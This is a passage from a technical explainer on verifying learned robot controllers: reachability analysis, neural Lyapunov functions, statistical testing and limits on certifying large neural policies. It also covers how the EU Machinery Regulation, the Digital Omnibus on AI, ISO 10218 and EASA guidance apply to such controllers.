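**Reachability analysis** computes all states the machine could reach if the model error took any value in the band at any moment. It can include motor limits and finite run times, and it gives tighter bounds than the formula for the certified set. In the running example, the certified velocity limit is twice the largest velocity error that the mismatch can cause, and an exact reachability calculation would remove this factor of two. On a grid, however, the computation grows rapidly with the number of joints. With 100 grid values per state variable, a single joint needs 10⁴ grid points, a two-joint arm 10⁸ and a six-joint arm 10²⁴. Faster methods enclose the reachable states in simple shapes, but these shapes also include states the machine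 cannot reach, which loosens the bounds again.

**Neural Lyapunov functions.** A neural network replaces V = r²/2. After training, a verification program divides the region into small boxes and proves that V decreases in each one. The network can fit the shape of the safe region better than a quadratic function, so it may certify more starting states. The proof applies to the model, so if f is unknown, the verifier also has to allow for η(x) in every box. Kallinikidis and colleagues took the largest error at densely sampled states for their learned coordinates, which leaves the error at the states in between unproved.

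**Testing.** Statistical testing needs no model. As in the previous section, 300 independent trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The test covers the real gearbox, the real sensors and every effect that a proof leaves out. But showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million laps of the running example, or seven months without a pause. Changing the controller or path would require a new test.

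Testing and proofs therefore complement each other. A few hundred laps would reveal a resonance that the certificate leaves out, but would miss rare combinations of states that it covers. If the machine works near people, a conventional barrier or a separate stop function should still protect them in case the tests and the certificate are both wrong.

### Large neural robot policies

Developers report the performance of large neural robot policies as success rates. Suppose a humanoid robot picks and packs parts on a production line with 96% success. This task is far harder than following a circle with one joint, and no GP controller could do it. But unlike a tracking bound, a success rate doesn't give a limit on how far the robot can stray from its intended motion. One attempt in 25 fails, and the rate alone doesn't show whether the robot left a part in the box or collided with something.

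No comparable bound is known for a policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The tracking certificate relies on a measured state, a short equation with one unknown function, and a prior for how quickly that function can vary. Such a policy has none of these, and its inputs have far too many dimensions for samples to cover them densely. Engineers can bound its success rate by testing, if future tasks resemble the test tasks.

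Many robots have joint controllers that follow the movements requested by a higher-level policy. A certificate for these controllers can guarantee that each joint stays within, say, 0.45 radians of the requested angle, provided that the policy only requests movements inside the certified region. The certificate doesn't ensure that the requested movements are safe, so the robot also needs a separate filter that checks them against the surroundings.

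### Rules for machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUR-Lex. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force. The new regulation's main consequence for machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, is that an outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. An outside body must also assess such systems when they are built into a machine.

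Whether this covers a GP controller depends on two questions. One is whether a model that no longer changes after training counts as "self-evolving", a term the regulation doesn't define. Intertek (2025), a company that sells certification services, argues that such frozen models probably count, because their behaviour still comes from learning. A reasonable argument against this reading is that the regulation requires the manufacturer to assess hazards that arise from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour during its life, which makes most sense for behaviour that changes after the sale.

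Official guidance on AI-based safety functions is still incomplete. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated in November 2026, reports that the European Commission has published four draft chapters of its own guide, but not the one on these functions, because the editorial group has not yet fully approved it.

The other question is whether the controller ensures a safety function. It does if the manufacturer relies on the certified error set, rather than a fence with an interlocked gate, to protect people from the arm. An engineer who wants to avoid an outside assessment therefore has a reason to keep the fence.

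Under the regulation, control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A certificate of this kind fits that requirement well, because the reference path plus the certified error set is such a space, supported by a calculation. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if they could lead to a hazard. A natural way to comply would be to have the controller accept a retrained model only after it has passed the check above.

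However, nothing in the regulation makes a 99% probability sufficient. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so the manufacturer can use a probabilistic argument in the risk assessment. The assessor would then have to judge whether the remaining 1% is acceptable for the harm in question and whether the prior can be trusted. The certificate can support a claim of conformity but can't establish it alone.

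The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law also on EUR-Lex, removes machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. Until the more specific requirements apply, the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

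Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system overlooks a person and leaves no record the driver could use to find out why. The Machinery Regulation partly meets this concern, since self-evolving systems must record data on their safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. But the records serve only to demonstrate conformity to the authorities, so the driver might still not see them.

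Few machines may be affected for now. The UK government expects relatively few machinery products to count as high-risk, according to a memorandum in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. A machine counts only if its AI is a safety component and the machine is already in a category that requires outside assessment. AI that only improves performance or convenience doesn't count. A learned tracking controller on a fenced-off machine would probably not count either.

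### Robot and aviation standards

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, centers on safety functions such as emergency stops and limits on speed and position. It requires these functions to keep working reliably when hardware fails. A tracking certificate doesn't meet this requirement because it doesn't cover sensor or processor failures.

A conventional safety controller can work alongside the learned controller, monitoring the joint's position and stopping the arm if it leaves a permitted zone. If the zone is slightly larger than the certified error set, such stops should be rare. The certificate also lets the engineer justify a narrower zone. The safety of people near the arm then depends on the conventional controller, and the learned one affects only how often the arm stops. This is probably the easiest way to use a GP controller in a factory today.

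The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to add this framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation.

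GP regression is a form of supervised learning, so the method falls within the proposal. A learned flight controller that acts without a person would need a higher level of autonomy, Level 3, which EASA explores only in the latest draft of its concept paper. That draft also adds reinforcement learning. In its existing guidance, EASA asks applicants to quantify how well a model generalises to new data, and η(x) does this unusually directly. The applicant would still have to show that the training data cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, which again involves the data map and the prior.
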